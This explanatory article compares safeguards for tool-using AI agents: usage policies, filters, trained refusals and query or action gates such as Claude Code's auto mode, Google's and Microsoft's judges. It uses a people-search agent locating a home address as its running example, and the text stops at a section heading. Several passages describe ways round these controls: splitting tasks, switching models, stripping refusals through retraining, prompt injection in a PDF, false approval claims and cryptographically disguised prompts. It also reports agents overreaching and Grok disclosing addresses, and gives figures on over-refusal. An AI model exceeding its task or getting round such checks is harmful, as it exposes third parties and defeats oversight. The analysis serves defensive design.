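# Built-in decision gates in AI agents compared with content filters and usage policies

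## Where a refusal can be enforced in an AI agent

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. Unlike a chatbot, which only writes text, an agent can also search the web, open files, run commands, send email or spend money, and it may take dozens of these steps in response to one instruction. For each step, the model writes a tool call, which is a request to run an operation outside the model. Ordinary software then runs the operation and returns the result.

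Companies that offer AI agents can try to prevent harmful use in several ways. They can forbid it in their terms of service, put a warning on the answer, filter the text going in and out, or train the model to decline. They can also build in a decision gate, a component that must approve a request before the agent returns results or acts. These controls work at different times and on different information, so one can catch a request that another cannot.

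"Ethical gating" is not a standard term. Most of the literature uses the term "guardrails", which, according to Šekrst, McHugh and Cefalu (2024) in *AI Ethics by Design*, became popular for technology that filters a language model's inputs and outputs. The term is used loosely, and a "guardrail" can be a list of banned words or a mechanism that stops a payment. Developers of coding agents talk about permission gates or permission prompts. Security researchers prefer "policy enforcement" and similar terms. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into "tool-call gates", and *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes "pre-action authorization". Robotics has an older term, "ethical governor", for a component that checks a robot's proposed action against coded rules before the robot carries it out.

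### The path of one request

Suppose an agent compiles profiles of people from public records, and a user gives it a name and asks where that person lives now.

Agents much like this exist. Lin, Pi and colleagues, in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation*, built one that starts from only a name. A planning component chooses searches, several workers run them in parallel, and another stage merges duplicates and resolves contradictions. The system then writes a report with citations. In February 2026 they ran it on ten people who had agreed to take part. It got 81% of its claims right and found 73% of the facts it could have found, in an hour and a half. A human analyst scored 95% and 93% but needed 4.2 hours. The team kept the agent away from data brokers, the companies that collect and sell personal information, but a less careful builder would not. Chen, Zhang and colleagues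 (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, report over 90% accuracy from their own profiling agent, within ten minutes and for less than three dollars a person. Both agents used public information and reduced the time or money needed to compile it.

Before requesting an address, the user opened an account and accepted some terms. The user types the request into an interface, and software may run an input filter over the text before the model receives it. The model then either declines or writes a tool call, such as a search of property records for the person's name. It reads the results and may search again many times. Eventually it drafts an answer, an output filter may check the draft, and the interface displays whatever has not been blocked.

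Commercial products follow this layout closely. Microsoft lets customers of its Foundry platform attach checks at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails*, the documentation for a programming framework, describes the same checkpoints. A check in that framework can allow the text, block it, redact part of it or trigger a retry. It can also hold a tool call until someone approves it.

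A checkpoint does nothing until somebody configures it. In one of Microsoft's examples, an agent has a violence control on its input and output but not on its tool calls or their results, so those go unscanned. Stricter settings on the underlying model do not help, because the agent's settings override them. An operator could truthfully say that the profile agent has guardrails even if none of its record searches were checked.

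The table places each control on the path.

| Control | Where it acts | What it has to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | At sign-up, then in any later review of the account | Nothing at the moment of the request; logs and complaints afterwards |
| Disclaimer | On the finished answer | The topic of the answer |
| Keyword filter | On the input, the output, or both | The literal characters |
| Content classifier | On any text that passes a checkpoint | The wording and whatever context the developer supplies |
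| Trained refusal | Inside the model, at any step | The conversation so far and the tool results |
| Query gate | Before a search runs, or before its results appear | The request, plus any account data, credentials or stated purpose that the designer makes available |
| Action gate | Before each tool call runs | The proposed operation and a chosen part of the session's history |

### What each control does with the question

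A usage policy is the set of written rules, usually part of the terms of service, about what a user may do with a system. The one for the profile agent would surely ban stalking. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), which documents an early agent that worked through a web browser, lists "compromising the privacy of others" among the forbidden uses. None of this stops the search. It gives the company grounds to close the account later, if its monitoring turns up the abuse. (How many users obey such rules is an empirical question of its own.)

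A disclaimer adds a warning to an answer but doesn't withhold it. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026) tested how chatbots handle requests for home addresses. Google's Gemini refused the first request, but after one follow-up question it listed several people-search services by name and noted that using an address to harass, stalk or threaten someone is illegal. That note doesn't keep the list from a stalker, who presumably already knows that stalking is illegal.

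Keyword filters block text that contains listed words or patterns. A rule against "home address" would stop the most direct request for one, but it would miss the running example, "where does this person live now", which contains neither word. It would also block someone who wants to change the home address on a driving licence. Filtering the agent's output for street addresses works better, since a successful answer has to include one, but it also prevents the agent from giving a restaurant's address.

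A content classifier is a trained model that scores a prompt or an answer for prohibited content, so it handles rewording far better. General-purpose classifiers mostly cover categories such as hate and violence, though, so they can miss an innocently worded question about where somebody lives. Microsoft offers a separate check for personally identifiable information, which should flag a home address, but it would presumably flag the user's own address too.

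Classifiers also tend to look at text one piece at a time. *AgentTrust* (2026) criticises Llama Guard, Meta's widely used classifier, as "not action-aware" because it judges a command that erases a disk by the surrounding text and not by the fact that the command can't be undone. *AgentGuardian* (2026) similarly criticises prompt filters in general for checking the prompt but ignoring the sequence of steps that follows. This makes decomposition possible, which means splitting a prohibited task into parts that each look harmless. A final check on the output partly compensates for these weaknesses. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) notes that an output filter can block a bad answer even after an attack has influenced the agent. In the profile agent's case, the address appears in the output however the user asked for it.

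A trained refusal is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests. It is the control most people have encountered, and it often works when the question is asked plainly. Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI all turned down Sherman's opening request. But its reliability varies widely between products. When Futurism gave xAI's Grok the names of 33 people who were not public figures, ten queries returned a correct and current home address, seven returned an outdated one, and four more included a work address. OpenAI reported that Operator refused every test request in the category "searching for sensitive personal data", as did the version that replaced it in May 2025.

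A trained refusal can draw on more context than the other text-based controls, because the model has the whole conversation and the search results. It applies wherever the model is used, but it doesn't carry over to other models. A determined misuser, meaning someone who will rephrase, split the task, change accounts or switch tools to get a prohibited result, can therefore take the question to another model. Lin and colleagues found that Claude and ChatGPT often refused to compile a profile that their own system, running on Qwen models, compiled without trouble. If the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, the user can also remove the refusal through further training. According to Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), further training removes the controls inside the model, while controls on the platform around it can persist. Platform controls,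 however, only bind people who use the platform.

A query gate decides whether to allow a request before the search runs or before its results appear. The decision may come from fixed rules, a person, or a judge model (a language model or classifier). If the decision is based only on the user's sentence, the gate is a content classifier in a different position and has all the same problems. Blocking the request before the search runs still helps, because there are then no results to leak. The larger advantage is that a gate can hold the request, require information that the sentence did not contain, such as a professional licence or a court case number, and then check it.

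Models have begun to do a weaker version of this themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 describes a model that tends to raise concerns earlier than its predecessors did, for instance by asking what a requested item is for before starting work. That will help with a careless user, but a dishonest one can give a false purpose.

### The process server and the stalker

To deliver court papers, process servers need to know where the people named in lawsuits live. Stalkers also need to know where their targets live, and both will type the same name into the profile agent and ask the same question.

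Both cases are real. ChatGPT included process servers when it told Sherman where addresses may legitimately turn up. Sherman also writes that for decades, abusive and violent people used people-search brokers to find their victims, and in some cases murdered them.

A classifier that receives only the sentence has to treat the process server and the stalker alike, so it either refuses both or helps both. More training can't change this, because the two users differ in who they are, their relationship to the person they are looking for, and what they will do when they arrive, none of which is in the text. A control that separates them needs evidence about at least one of these, and collecting it takes up the process server's time and intrudes on their privacy. Many requests are easier. A user who says he wants to frighten his ex-wife has supplied the evidence himself, and a decent classifier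 or trained refusal should catch the request.

### A harmful user and a wayward agent

People who write about safe agents often have one of two dangers in mind. One is that the agent helps a user who intends harm. The other is that the agent does something a well-meaning user never wanted, either because it overreached or because someone else diverted it. Attackers usually divert agents through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in a web page or file that the agent will read.

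Developers distinguish malicious use from prompt injection in their own testing. OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by whether the user, the model or the website was the misaligned party. Anthropic evaluates malicious use and prompt injection separately. *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, distinguishes both from harm under benign instructions, where nobody involved is hostile and the agent fails to combine two facts, such as an allergy and an ingredient. General discussions of "gates" tend to lose this distinction, which is a serious mistake because a gate against prompt injection may do nothing about malicious use.

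Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a well-documented gate of the second kind, an action gate, which judges tool calls before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: it is overeager, it makes an honest mistake, a prompt injection hijacks it, or it pursues some goal of its own. The list does not include malicious users. The gate's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and one of its main tasks is to decide whether the user authorised the action. File reads and searches skip the classifier because they can't modify anything.

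By its own standards, a gate that works on this principle should allow the search for the address, because the user explicitly authorised it and it doesn't delete, overwrite or send out anything that belongs to the user. PolicyLayer, a vendor of rules for tool calls, applies the same reasoning in its catalogue. It labels a tool that searches leaked databases for people's phone numbers and email addresses "low risk" because the tool only reads. That rating is sensible if the worry is damage to the user's systems, but the reading itself harms the person whose details are in the database.

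Confirmation prompts have the same weakness. OpenAI had Operator ask the user before it sent an email or completed a purchase, and credited these confirmations with cutting the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. They work well against errors such as ordering the wrong item, but they don't stop deliberate misuse, because a user who intends harm, such as a stalker, will approve the action.

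Some gates now include rules that a user's request cannot override. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes "hard denies", which are actions the classifier should never approve even on request, such as sending code or secrets to an outside destination. Such rules are better suited to preventing misuse, but the user can still switch to another mode or run the command by hand. That is reasonable for a safeguard against accidents, though it makes the gate poorly suited to stopping a user who intends misuse.

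### Error rates when misuse is rare

Any of these controls can make two kinds of error. A false negative is a harmful request or action that the control allows, and a false positive is a legitimate one that it blocks. A false positive that takes the form of a refusal is usually called an over-refusal. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful cases allowed, and the false-positive rate is the share of legitimate cases blocked.

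Blocking fewer harmless actions usually means missing more dangerous ones. Anthropic published both rates for its two-stage action gate. The fast first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding a slower second stage to review whatever the first had flagged cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%, a rough figure because it rests on only 52 real cases. Trained refusals show a similar trade-off. Operator refused harmful tasks very reliably, but it passed only 55% of the over-refusal tests in OpenAI's standard evaluation, against 90% for GPT-4o. The trade-off is not inevitable, since on a separate OpenAI measure Operator's successor reduced over-refusal from 0.3 to 0.13 without getting worse at refusing harmful requests.

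How well a gate works in practice depends on how common misuse is, as well as on the gate's error rates. In an invented example, the profile agent receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. Its query gate misses 10% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.4% of the rest.

- Malicious requests stopped: 100 × 0.90 = 90.
- Legitimate requests stopped: 999,900 × 0.004 ≈ 4,000.

So the gate stops about 4,090 requests, of which roughly 2% are malicious. For every stalker, it turns away about 44 process servers, old friends and people trying to return a lost wallet. Most of its refusals are wrong, even though both error rates look excellent, because legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones by ten thousand to one. If one request in a hundred were malicious, the same gate would stop 9,000 malicious requests and 3,960 legitimate ones, and most of its refusals would be correct.

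Whether 4,000 wrongful blocks is too many depends on how much harm each one does. If the gate only requires a process server to enter a case number and lets her continue a minute later, the inconvenience is small compared with the benefit of keeping addresses from 90 stalkers, but closing her account would do much more harm. A human could also review every blocked request, but the reviewer would read about 45 files for each real case, and people who almost always find nothing tend to stop looking carefully.

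The 90 also shouldn't be taken at face value, because it is a count of requests and a determined misuser makes more than one. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, he would have a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in seven attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and the odds depend on how the gate treats repeated requests. A gate that recognises the same account asking about the same person could block him for much longer, while one that evaluates each request separately lets him learn from each refusal.

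## How decision gates are designed

A design document shows what a gate's makers wanted it to do, including whether they were more worried about a user who intends harm or an agent that strays from its instructions. It is weak evidence that the gate works, especially when the makers are selling it. Most of the new designs for AI agents focus on straying agents, although the oldest design they descend from was meant to stop malicious users.

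### Two ancestors

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) explained why no commercial system could let them do so safely. The usual defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but Anderson's panel worried about a malicious user with a legitimate account. The panel complained that manufacturers had assumed a friendly environment and built controls that could contain only accidents and errors. Many agent gates today rest on the same assumption and have the same limit.

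The panel recommended a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a user's program to reach data, another program or a device. The monitor uses a table with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. For each attempt, it looks up the matching cell and allows or refuses access.

Anderson set three requirements for any mechanism that implements this idea:

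1. Nobody can tamper with it.
2. The system always invokes it.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third requirement matters because only a mechanism small enough to check exhaustively can be shown to be secure. The Air Force already had teams that tried to break into its systems, but Anderson pointed out that such teams can only reveal flaws. If they find none, the system's security is still unknown.

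A Honeywell computer of the period failed on all three counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the machine suspended that check whenever the operating system was working on the user's behalf. Even if the operating system is counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify, and attack teams had broken into it several times.

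A reference monitor depends on the system identifying each user correctly, which Anderson explicitly left outside the concept, and on some outside authority deciding what that user may see. In the Air Force, that authority was the clearance system. Someone who opens an account with a people-search agent has no clearance, so the agent's operator has to invent an equivalent.

The other precursor to decision gates came from military robotics. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, described a component that sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. They took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits.

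The governor turns sensor readings and mission data into logical statements, for example that the robot has identified the target, or that the target is close to a cultural landmark. It then compares those statements with prohibitions, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and obligations, which come from the rules of engagement alone. The robot may fire only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation does. If both conditions are met, the governor must still find a weapon and firing position that keep collateral damage acceptable. If the governor blocks a lethal action, it substitutes a harmless one and reports the failed constraint so that the robot's planning software or a human commander can choose another course.

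Arkin and colleagues kept the laws of war in long-term storage, where any change needed two people's keys, and put the rules for a particular mission somewhere easier to edit. Several gates for AI agents now separate fixed rules from adjustable ones in a similar way.

The scheme's designers stated openly that it assumes the robot can tell a combatant from a civilian. The rule "Do not attack civilians" can be written in one line of logic, but recognising a civilian is much harder. A query gate with a rule against helping stalkers has the same difficulty recognising a stalker. The governor ran as a prototype in a simulator, and according to the science writer Hyman, Arkin did not know whether the US Defense Department would ever use it. Arkin told Robohub, a robotics news site, that he expected the approach to carry over to service robots and that his group had already developed a version for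 health care.

### Gates made only of rules

*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (Bhattarai and Vu, 2026) applies the reference monitor to language models. A model reads its instructions and any documents it retrieves as one stream of text, with no unforgeable mark to show where each part came from, so a planted sentence can pass for an instruction. Bhattarai and Vu therefore treat the model as an untrusted planner and put all enforcement in a Command Gate, which is ordinary software outside the model.

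At the gate, the model proposes an action by choosing from a fixed list and filling in the details. A policy checker that contains no language model then allows or denies the proposal. If the checker allows it, a trusted adapter translates the proposal into a real tool call and runs it, so the model never writes the real call for any consequential tool.

The formal definition has four parts. There is a finite set of action types, such as "retrieve" or "send email". There is a system of types for the details, so that an email needs a recipient, a subject and a body. There is a set of policy conditions, and there is a function, written σ, that gives the verdict:

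σ(action, details, context) = allow or deny

The context includes the user's identity, the scope of the session and security labels on the data. The function σ is deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same verdict. Bhattarai and Vu give a theorem that no model output can make a correctly built gate run an action that σ denies.

Their worked example is a research assistant that can retrieve and read documents, write to its memory and send email. One policy forbids it to email confidential material unless somebody has first released that material through a separate, logged action. An attacker hides an instruction in a PDF, which fools the model into proposing to email a secret key to the attacker. The checker finds that the key came from a confidential source and that nobody released it, so it denies the email and records why.

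The people-search request is harder to control in this way. An operator could define an action called "find home address" that needs a court case number, and let σ allow it only when the court's own records list the case and name the person as a party. A stalker's arguments would then have no effect on the decision. But the research assistant also has a "retrieve" action whose only detail is a free-text query, which can hold any question. If the profile agent has one too, the model can put the request for an address into that query, and the action will still be on the approved list. To prevent this, the operator has to remove the general search, restrict which records it reaches, or add something that interprets the query.

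Bhattarai and Vu say their gate enforces permissions but does not prevent every harm, because a user with permission to send email can still send harmful content. They also accept that conservative policies will block some legitimate actions, and propose keeping wrongful blocks under 5%. The paper proposes tests but reports no results, so this figure is only a target. For the million requests in the invented example above, 5% would mean about 50,000 wrongful blocks.

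*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a working gate of roughly this kind. The gate intercepts each tool call, extracts all the text from its arguments and compares that text with 22 patterns for known attacks on databases and files and for leaks of personal identifiers. It then checks the call against written policies and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer, who has five minutes to respond while the agent waits.

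Much of this is a keyword filter applied to tool calls, and it makes the same kind of mistakes as other keyword filters. When Yuan and colleagues ran 500 harmless calls through the gate, it wrongly flagged six, all ordinary database queries containing an "or" condition. They also say the gate has no effect on calls made outside the software it monitors, so it meets Anderson's second requirement only if the operator has blocked every way to make such calls.

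*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) calls the general form an "approval gate". The gate first applies rules that deny actions, which override all other rules, then applies rules that allow actions, and refers any remaining actions to a person. The designer sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. An address lookup should count as irreversible because the user can't unlearn the address.

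### Gates that use a judge model

Fixed rules can check a refund against a limit, but they can't determine whether the instruction "clean up old branches" authorises an agent to delete branches colleagues are still using. Google, Microsoft and Anthropic therefore all use a trained model to make such judgements. Their designs differ mainly in what information the model receives and who sets the rules.

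| Gate | What the judge receives | Who writes the rules | What happens after a denial | Threat it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's semantic governance policies | The user's request, chat history, available tools, written rules and proposed call | The customer's administrators or compliance staff | The agent receives a denial message in place of the call | Wayward agent, through the intent check; harmful user too, if the customer writes suitable rules |
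| Microsoft's Decision-1 gatekeeper | The user's task, what the agent has read and the proposed action | The agent's developer, who sets the questions and thresholds | The action does not run; borderline cases go to a person | Wayward agent |
| Claude Code's auto mode | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Anthropic, with parts that the user can edit | The agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way; repeated denials stop it | Wayward agent |

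Google Cloud places its judge at a gateway between the agent and the model that plans its actions. When the model proposes a tool call, the gateway intercepts the response before the agent receives it. The judge, also a language model, checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the customer's rules. A call has to pass both tests. If a user asks for a summary of a calendar and the model proposes to send an email, the call fails the first test. If a rule caps automatic refunds at $75 and the user asks for $89, the refund call fails the second.

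Customers write these rules in ordinary English, and a rule can cover every tool or just one. According to Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, customers can test rules in a "dry run" that records verdicts but blocks nothing. They can also replace the judge's explanation of a denial with their own message. This matters because an explanation that helps honest users correct a mistake also helps determined misusers refine their next attempt.

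Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reported the product's preview in November and Google's caveat that verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. The gate also does not evaluate streamed responses, which the model sends piece by piece as it writes them. Both are serious faults by Anderson's standards. A customer can avoid the second by turning streaming off, but nobody can test a language model completely.

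Microsoft's design gives the model a narrower job. Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) describes a pattern built around Decision-1, a model that writes no prose and only assigns probabilities to fixed answers. It receives five questions about each proposed action:

- Is the action within the scope of the task?
- Is it destructive?
- Does it come from injected instructions?
- Is the risk low, medium, high or critical?
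- Should the system allow it, ask a human or block it?

Ordinary code then compares the probabilities with thresholds. In a hypothetical setup, a developer blocks any action with an injection probability above 0.8 and sends anything between 0.3 and 0.8 to a person. The developer can make the gate more or less cautious by changing these two numbers, and can see exactly why the gate stopped an action. In one of Microsoft's examples, the user asks for a $45 refund and the agent proposes $450. The question about scope should catch this mismatch.

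Microsoft reports that the model never changed its answer when testers paraphrased, reversed or shuffled the options, and changed it 1.3% of the time on average across a wider range of alterations. Consistency is useful, but a model can also be consistently wrong. Microsoft names three dangers, which are an agent that exceeds its task, irreversible damage and prompt injection, but it does not include malicious users. A stalker's search is within the scope of his task, destroys nothing and doesn't result from injected text. The risk question might still flag the search if the developer defines risk to include harm to other people. Sending the case to a human helps only if that person is not the stalker.

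Microsoft and Anthropic disagree about how much information the judge should receive. Microsoft supplies the emails, files and web pages that the agent has read, in a field separate from the user's task, so that the judge can determine whether the task or this material prompted the action. Anthropic withholds this material from the judge, along with everything the agent has written except its tool calls. This keeps instructions planted in documents from reaching the judge, and keeps the agent's plausible justifications from influencing the judge's decision.

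The drawback is that the classifier can't determine where the agent got its information. If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found the job's identifier in a search or made it up. Anthropic has some evidence for its choice. When its engineers restored the missing text, the classifier did worse on a set of real cases in which the agent had overreached. When they left that text out and removed the user's messages too, the classifier missed fewer dangerous actions than any other version but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

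Auto mode reduces the classifier's workload by sending it only some actions. File reads skip the classifier, and so do edits inside the project folder, because the user can review those edits later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and launches of sub-agents (helper agents that take on part of the work) go through it. The classifier's first stage is fast, gives only a yes or no and leans towards blocking, while the second stage reasons at length.

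Sub-agents need a separate check because they treat the main agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so every task looks authorised within the sub-agent. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the main agent delegates a task, while the user's actual request is still available for comparison, and again when the results come back. Any gate that relies on the user's wishes needs a similar check, or an agent could get permission for an action by delegating it.

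When Claude Code denies an action, it gives the agent the reason and instructs it to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent stops and the user decides how to proceed. If no user is available, the session ends. Deferring to the user works well when the user is honest, since a wrong denial delays them by only a few seconds, but it also lets a malicious user make the decision.

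The rules that come with auto mode have the same emphasis. More than twenty rules cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and bypassing review. Users can edit them and choose which outside services count as trusted. An operator that wanted to restrain its own customers would have to stop them from editing the rules.

### What the user wants and what the rules allow

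An intent check compares a proposed action with the user's request, while a rule check compares it with what the operator permits. In Google's finance example, as Pogorelec describes it, a company's agent can read files, send email and delete drafts. Its one rule allows unreleased quarterly results to go only to company addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The agent reads a document with hidden text telling it to delete some drafts, and the intent check stops the deletion because the user never asked for it. When the agent then proposes to email the results to an outside investor, the rule check stops the email, and would do so even if the user wanted it sent.

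The stalker's search passes an intent check because he asked for it, and an explicit request is more likely to pass. Anthropic's classifier is deliberately strict about vague instructions, so it may block a deletion when an honest user says "clean up my branches," while a user who spells out exactly what he wants provides the evidence of consent it checks for. The underlying model might still refuse the stalker, but that refusal would come from its training rather than the gate.

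Google's intent check is on by default and works even if the customer has written no rules. A company that only switches on the gate therefore gets some protection against an agent that strays. It has to write rules before the product gives it any protection against a user who intends harm.

Rules for decision gates are difficult to write. Google Cloud warns customers that its judge handles exact limits better than words like "reasonable", and gives "angry shoppers" as an example of a term too subjective to enforce. "Do not help stalkers" has the same problem. A rule that allows searches for a private person's home address only with a court case number is much easier to apply, but it also blocks people trying to find an old friend or return a lost wallet.

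Even a precise rule can depend on the user's word. In another of Google's examples, an agent may not launch a marketing campaign without a manager's approval. When the user tells it to launch, the gate blocks the launch because the conversation contains no approval. The user then says that a named manager has approved the budget, and the gate allows the launch. The judge checks only whether the conversation mentions an approval, so a false statement would also pass. The refusal is a useful reminder for an honest employee who forgot a step, but it also shows a dishonest one what to claim.

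The gate can avoid this problem by taking the fact from a source the user can't write to. The manager could approve the campaign in a separate system, or the gate could look up the case number in the court's records. The Command Gate is better designed for this because its verdict can depend on context that trusted software fills in. It loses that advantage if the model fills in the context from what the user has told it. A judge model can also work together with a fixed check. For example, the model could recognize that a vaguely worded query is a request for a home address, and ordinary code could then check whether this user may have it. Google recommends using its judge model alongside conventional access controls.

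### Before the search or before the answer

Suppose the profile agent's operator has written the rule about court cases and must decide where to enforce it. A user types a woman's name and asks where she lives now.

A query gate runs before retrieval, so when it blocks a request, there are no results to leak. It can use the question, the account and any evidence the user has supplied. For example, it can require a case number, confirm that the case exists, check that the woman's name appears in it and count how often this account has asked about her. But it has to decide without knowing what the search will return. Several women may share the name, and the search might find a home address, an office address or nothing at all. The gate will therefore sometimes block a request that would have returned only a shop's address.

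This is close to an arrangement that Anderson thought feasible even on 1972 computers. He wrote that a query system could be reasonably secure if it checked every reference to the database and gave users no other way to use the computer. An agent that can also browse the web and run its own code does not meet the second condition.

A gate placed between retrieval and answer can check the retrieved records. It can confirm that the result is a home address and that it belongs to the woman in the court case, not a namesake. It can also detect that the address is the user's own, which would remove one common false positive. If the search has also returned a court order that forbids the user to contact her, the gate can refuse on that ground. The earlier gate would have to run its own search to find that order. Because the profile agent combines the results of many searches, a late gate can evaluate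 the finished profile, whereas a gate on individual tool calls checks one harmless-looking piece at a time.

The late gate still lacks information about the user's purpose, because property records describe the woman but not why he is asking. It also acts after the agent has collected the data, so its exact position matters. If it sits between the search tool and the model, it can withhold the address before the model reads it. If it sits between the model and the user, the model already has the address and may have saved it to memory or used it in another search. The gate must also recognise the address in whatever form the model has written it.

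Bhattarai and Vu's design avoids relying on recognition by giving a security label to every retrieved item and every channel through which an answer can leave. The labels run from "untrusted" through "internal" to "confidential", and a public chat window has the lowest. Information can't move to a lower label without the separate release action. An operator could label home addresses confidential and permit their release only after a confirmed case number. The system can also require the model to compose public answers only from sources whose labels permit it. This stricter version is safer for addresses because Bhattarai and Vu don't promise to clean free text perfectly.

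The three commercial gates mostly act before retrieval. Google's engine checks proposed tool calls but, by design, not conversation, and Google Cloud lists a separate product, Model Armor, for masking personal information in responses. Microsoft's gatekeeper checks proposed actions too. Claude Code also scans what its tools return for planted instructions, but when it finds one, it adds a warning and still passes the text along. An operator who wanted to stop a retrieved address from reaching the user would have to add another control. The operator would also need another control for an address from the model's training or an earlier search, because the model can repeat it without a tool call, so a gate on tool calls never runs.

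With a gate in each position, the process server enters her case number before the search and receives an address only for the person named in that case. A stalker with no case can't run the search, but one who is suing his target has a genuine case number and passes the first gate. He then gets the address unless the records contain something against him, in which case the second gate stops him.

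## What theory says filters and gates can guarantee

The stalker who sues his target can get her address even though both gates work as designed. A gate can also fail more simply, by allowing something its rules prohibit. Theorists have proved results that bear on both failures. A gate that checks actions against fixed rules can guarantee that those actions follow the rules. This is much easier than judging what text means, and a filter that does that can't offer a guarantee.

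A guarantee here means a control works against every possible request, including requests that a skilled attacker designs to get past it. A control without a guarantee may still stop most misuse.

### Judging text by its meaning

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) defines "censorship" as any method a provider uses to restrict a model's inputs or outputs. Some methods, such as keyword filters, check only the characters. Others check the meaning, for example whether a text explains how to commit a crime. Glukhov and colleagues argue that no method that checks meaning can be fully reliable.

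The argument starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result about what computer programs do. If some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that behavior. Acting as malware is one such behavior, so no filter can sort every program correctly into harmful and harmless.

The theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited memory and that the filter must always answer and never be wrong. Real computers have limited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. They point to malware detection as a sign that the problem is still hard. That is fair, but people also find imperfect malware detectors well worth running. The theorem matters most for agents that write and run code, and has little bearing on the question "where does this person live now", which isn't a program.

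Glukhov and colleagues offer a separate argument for texts of limited length. Suppose a model can put its answer into any code the user asks for, and the user can decode it. Suppose also that the censor must treat an encoded prohibited text as prohibited, since the user can read it. Then any harmless sentence might be a prohibited one in disguise, and "have a nice day" could stand for a home address. A censor that receives only the output, and doesn't know the user's code, has no way to rule this out for any sentence. If Σⁿ is the set of all texts up to length n, and P is the set of permitted texts, there are only two consistent choices:

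P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

In other words, the censor must prohibit everything or permit everything.

The proof is valid, but it depends on a very demanding standard, under which a sentence is unacceptable if any code could turn it into something bad. A censor that reads the user's instructions as well might detect the request for a code, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such a censor. They also note that attackers usually don't know in advance which outputs the censor permits. Without that knowledge, an attacker would need a code that works on any text, and the output may look encoded.

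### A filter weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for at least some models, a harmful request can be disguised as ordinary writing. Such a disguise would make the request much harder to catch.

In their setup, a filter reads each prompt before a powerful, untrusted model receives it. The filter's designers can try prompts on the model, but once in use the filter can't inspect the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training. The filter must accept most innocent prompts and run much faster than the model. The speed assumption is realistic, because a large filter adds delay and cost to every request. Llama Guard 4, for example, has about 12 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

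The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but takes a set amount of computing to solve. In the standard version, the solver starts with a number r and squares it t times in a row, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number n:

solution = r^(2^t) mod n

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the two primes whose product is n and can use them to solve it in far fewer steps.

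Ball and colleagues show how to hide a harmful request in a prompt that reads as innocent. They start with a program that writes innocent prompts, choosing the wording at random. The researchers replace those random choices with the harmful request, locked in a time-lock puzzle, in a form that looks random. They then construct a model that recovers the choices from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the request. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't tell this prompt from an innocent one.

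If the filter accepts 99% of the innocent prompts, it must therefore also accept about 99% of the disguised ones. It can catch more of them only by wrongly blocking innocent prompts at nearly the same rate.

The theorem establishes that for any varied set of innocent prompts, there is some model that a weak filter can't protect. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) suggested more broadly that attackers will always find a way through any such filter. Ball and colleagues built such a model to prove the theorem, and they grant that its behaviour may seem contrived. A commercial model might never look for a puzzle in a prompt's wording.

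Their reply is that anyone who imposes a filter on models they can't inspect needs the filter to work for all of them. This is a good reply for a regulator but a weaker one for a company filtering its own model, since the company can study that model and doesn't need the filter to work for every other one.

The theorem also depends on time-lock puzzles being as slow to solve as cryptographers believe. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses affect the standard puzzle. Cryptographers have built other time-lock puzzles on a different problem, which they hope will also resist quantum computers. If every version were easy to solve, this proof would fail, but that alone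 wouldn't make filters reliable.

Ball and colleagues prove a related result about output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The result applies when the harm in an answer is hard to recognise, as in their example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain clients. They accept that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. A home address in plain text is fairly easy to recognise, so the theorem poses little problem for the profile agent's output filter.

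### What this means for refusals inside the model

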